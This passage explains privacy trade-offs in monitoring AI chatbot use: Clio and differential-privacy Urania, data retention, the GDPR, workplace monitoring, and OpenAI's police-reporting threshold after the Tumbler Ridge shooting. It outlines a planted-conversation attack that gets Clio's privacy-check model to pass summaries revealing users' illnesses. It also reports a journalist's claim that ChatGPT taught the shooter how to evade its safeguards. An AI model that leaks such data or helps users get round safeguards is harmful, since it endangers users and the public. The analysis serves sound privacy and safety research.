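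In another test, the attack had extracted the illness from 163 cluster descriptions across four families of models. The model that runs the final privacy check flagged none of these descriptions and gave more than half of them the best possible score. Its stated reasons were that they contained no names or places and that age and gender are common information.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but thinks it would take far more effort than the reward justifies. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations, and random sampling would have to select the planted ones. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users in the pilot's results, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not cover attackers who plant conversations, and that malicious actors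 already send Claude enormous numbers of requests.

Sampling is probably the better of the two protections. If a study used one conversation in 1,000 (an invented figure), the target's conversation would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, which makes the attack a poor way to learn about a particular person. An attacker who needed 49 planted conversations in the sample would also have to send about 49,000, though the distillers described earlier could do that easily.

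### Differential privacy and the rare individual

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee where Clio relies on models following instructions. It limits how much one record can change what a system publishes. If x and x′ are two datasets that differ by one record, a system M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy when, for every set of possible outputs E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

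A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. When ε is 1 and δ is practically zero, adding your conversation can make any output at most 2.7 times as likely.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system like Clio that guarantees differential privacy. It finds cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means, adds random noise to the size of each cluster, and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. A language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts as well, and a second model describes each cluster from its most frequent keywords without seeing any conversation. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the three noisy steps.

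The noise reduces accuracy, mostly for small groups. If the step that counts cluster sizes has an ε of 0.5, its typical error is about three conversations. That hardly matters in a cluster of 3,000, but it makes a cluster of three impossible to tell from an empty one. Annamalai and colleagues note that Urania covers noticeably fewer topics than a system without the guarantee. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which applied Urania to requests for Google's image tool Nano Banana, reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to non-private ones. Both findings can be true, since a summary of common topics can read well even when rare topics are missing.

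For a misuse monitor, the missing topics are the problem. Let f be the chance that the system reports a bomb plot when the data contain no such conversation, and r the chance that it reports one when a single conversation about a plot is present. The definition then gives

r ≤ e^ε · f + δ

If f is 0.1%, ε is 1 and δ is negligible, the recall r is at most 0.27%. A recall of 80% would be possible only if ε were at least ln(800), or about 6.7. Improving the language model cannot raise the limit on recall, because the guarantee itself requires hiding the presence of any one record.

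A campaign with many conversations is easier to detect because Urania protects each conversation rather than each user. The limit on detecting someone with m conversations is roughly e^(mε) · f, so at an ε of 1, seven conversations remove any useful limit. Unfortunately, this also applies to a patient who discusses one illness in seven separate chats.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With ε at 25, between 15% and 51% of the illnesses the attack named were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. With ε at 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Both settings provide very weak privacy guarantees, since even e²⁵ is about 72 billion, and the researchers chose them mainly for comparison. A provider could reasonably use differential privacy to publish statistics about misuse, but it would still need identifiable records to stop the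 people responsible.

### How long providers keep conversations

Many business customers used to avoid this kind of storage through zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their requests and replies. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended that option for its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it now keeps requests and replies for 30 days because some attacks, such as probing, become visible only across many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that Anthropic does not train on the data.

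By default, no Anthropic employee can read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, for example when an automated system has flagged something. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Businesses objected to the new rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic's promise of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that would store monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models from November 2026, still gives 30 days as the standard minimum retention period. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable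 models with zero retention for their own internal applications, though Anthropic can withdraw this exemption if they misuse it. The exemption does not mention the more restricted Mythos models.

Filters that check requests as they arrive still cover exempt customers, but Anthropic cannot compare those customers' old conversations, so it will miss some attacks, by its own reasoning in June. Choosing the customers carefully reduces that risk, though an intruder could still use a key stolen from a trustworthy company. Storing conversations under the customer's control would help investigate such an intruder, but it would help less if the customer were the suspect and could delete the evidence.

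Other developers have had similar terms. In 2025, OpenAI kept API requests for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, and offered zero retention to approved customers. Google kept requests to its Gemini API for 55 days. It also kept consumer chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them, and stored these separately from the user's account. A court can also override a deletion promise. For several months in 2025, a US judge made OpenAI preserve chats that users had deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case.

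A patient attacker can wait out any retention limit, including one of 30 days. A provider could delete the text and keep only the scores for longer. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms allowed this, letting the company keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. But once the text is gone, a reviewer cannot check whether an old score was a mistake.

### What the GDPR requires

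The GDPR allows a company to monitor if it can justify doing so. Under the principle of purpose limitation, the company must collect data for a specific, stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. A provider that stores conversations to detect attacks could not simply hand them to its advertising department. It must also delete them when it no longer needs them for that purpose, and may not keep them just because they might be useful one day.

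The company also needs a legal basis. Consent is a poor one for catching misuse, because a fraudster could refuse it. Providers are more likely to rely on legitimate interests, which requires that the interest is real, that the processing is necessary for it, and that, on balance, the processing does not unduly harm the people concerned. The regulation lists fraud prevention as one such interest. Stateful monitoring is open to challenge on necessity. If a list of 30 suspicious requests catches nearly as much misuse as a complete archive, the archive is hard to defend. Conversations about health, religion, politics or sex life need a further justification, and a provider cannot reliably filter them out before reading them.

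Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Losing a free chatbot account may not qualify, but losing a tool that one's business depends on might. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person consented, that person must be able to get a human to intervene and to contest the result. The appeals described earlier may or may not provide this. Having an employee approve whatever the software recommends doesn't necessarily take the decision outside Article 22. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A risk score that nearly always leads to a ban could raise the same issue.

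A company must carry out an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment has to describe the monitoring, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how the company will address them. Large-scale monitoring of private conversations would almost certainly require one. For a campaign monitor, a useful assessment would include the number of innocent people the company expects to flag, which it can estimate from the base rate before reading any conversations.

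### Employers in Europe and the United States

Employers can rely on consent even less than AI providers can. European regulators advised in 2017 that employees can seldom consent freely, because they depend on their employer. Employers therefore usually need another legal basis for monitoring, and national law may add conditions. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say before a company introduces technology that can monitor staff.

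The European Court of Human Rights set out the main questions about workplace monitoring in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). An employer had read an engineer's messages, some of them to his fiancée and brother, and dismissed him for personal use of a work account. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy because its courts had not properly examined whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring would go, whether the employer had a good enough reason, and whether something less intrusive would have worked.

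Those questions suggest monitoring in stages in the case of the sales analyst who retrieves a few extra customer records each day. The employer could tell staff that it will count retrievals, count them for everyone, and read an individual's prompts only if that person's count rises without an innocent explanation, such as a new assignment. Reading every prompt from the start might catch the analyst sooner but would be much harder to justify.

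US employers have more freedom. The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which restricts the interception of messages, has exceptions for consent and for some monitoring by the system's provider. Employers can often obtain consent through a policy that staff accept when they join. States have added some limits. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, and California gives employees of larger companies rights to see and delete some of their data. An American company may therefore be able to use a monitor on its staff in Texas but have to redesign it for its staff in Munich.

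### When to tell the police

Privacy law allows some disclosures in emergencies. The GDPR lets a company share data when that is necessary to protect someone's life. The US Stored Communications Act lets the providers it covers give messages to the authorities if the providers believe in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury and that there is no time to wait. Neither law requires these disclosures, so the company has to set its own threshold for making them.

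OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to the police came under scrutiny after a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the year before and had considered telling the police. It decided against this because the activity did not indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI said it tries not to report too readily because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns.

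Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that it would now report the same account. AFP's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026) quotes the letter, which says OpenAI had changed its policies "several months ago". That suggests the new rules were in place before the attack, but OpenAI had not applied them to an account it had already banned. A company that lowers its threshold for reporting should probably review its most serious old cases.

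The attacker also had a second ChatGPT account. According to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, OpenAI discovered it only after the police named the attacker, despite systems meant to stop banned users from returning. OpenAI therefore made its decision about the first account without knowing what the second contained.

The case for disclosure is that a provider may know something nobody else does, and that banning an account does not stop a person from acting. The police can also combine a report with other information. CityNews describes a banned account on the gaming platform Roblox and disturbing posts on other websites, which OpenAI may not have seen. A vague warning from one company might have looked more serious alongside this other evidence.

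The first argument against reporting users to the police is that most reports may concern innocent people. If one user in ten million is planning an attack, and a company reports every such user along with one in every million innocent users, about ten of every eleven reports concern innocent people. Some will be novelists, and others will be people in distress who told a chatbot about violent thoughts because they were afraid to tell anyone else. If people in distress expect a visit from the police, they may stop talking about these thoughts at all. Armed officers can also make a mental health crisis worse.

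Whether one correct report in eleven is enough depends heavily on what the police can do with the reports. In an earlier example, reporting an innocent person counted as 200 units of harm. If reporting a real attacker prevented 10,000 units of harm, a report would be justified when the probability that the person was a real attacker was about 2%. If the police could stop only one such attacker in ten, reporting a real attacker would prevent 1,000 units on average, and the threshold would rise to about 17%. One in eleven, or about 9%, lies between the two. Requiring the danger to be "imminent" is also questionable for this reason, because it excludes cases in which the danger is real but months away, when the police or a doctor might have the most time to help.

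Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that privacy commissioners faulted the company for, among other things, collecting too much personal information to train its models. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province has sued the company for failing to notify the authorities about the attacker's chats. The two complaints are compatible, because a company can collect less data about everyone and still act on a serious threat that it has already found and reviewed.

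Much of the evidence in the case remains private. A journalist who has published some of the attacker's conversations says that ChatGPT taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI has gone to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents. Until a court or regulator sees the full record, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's staff misjudged the account or correctly applied a threshold that was too high.
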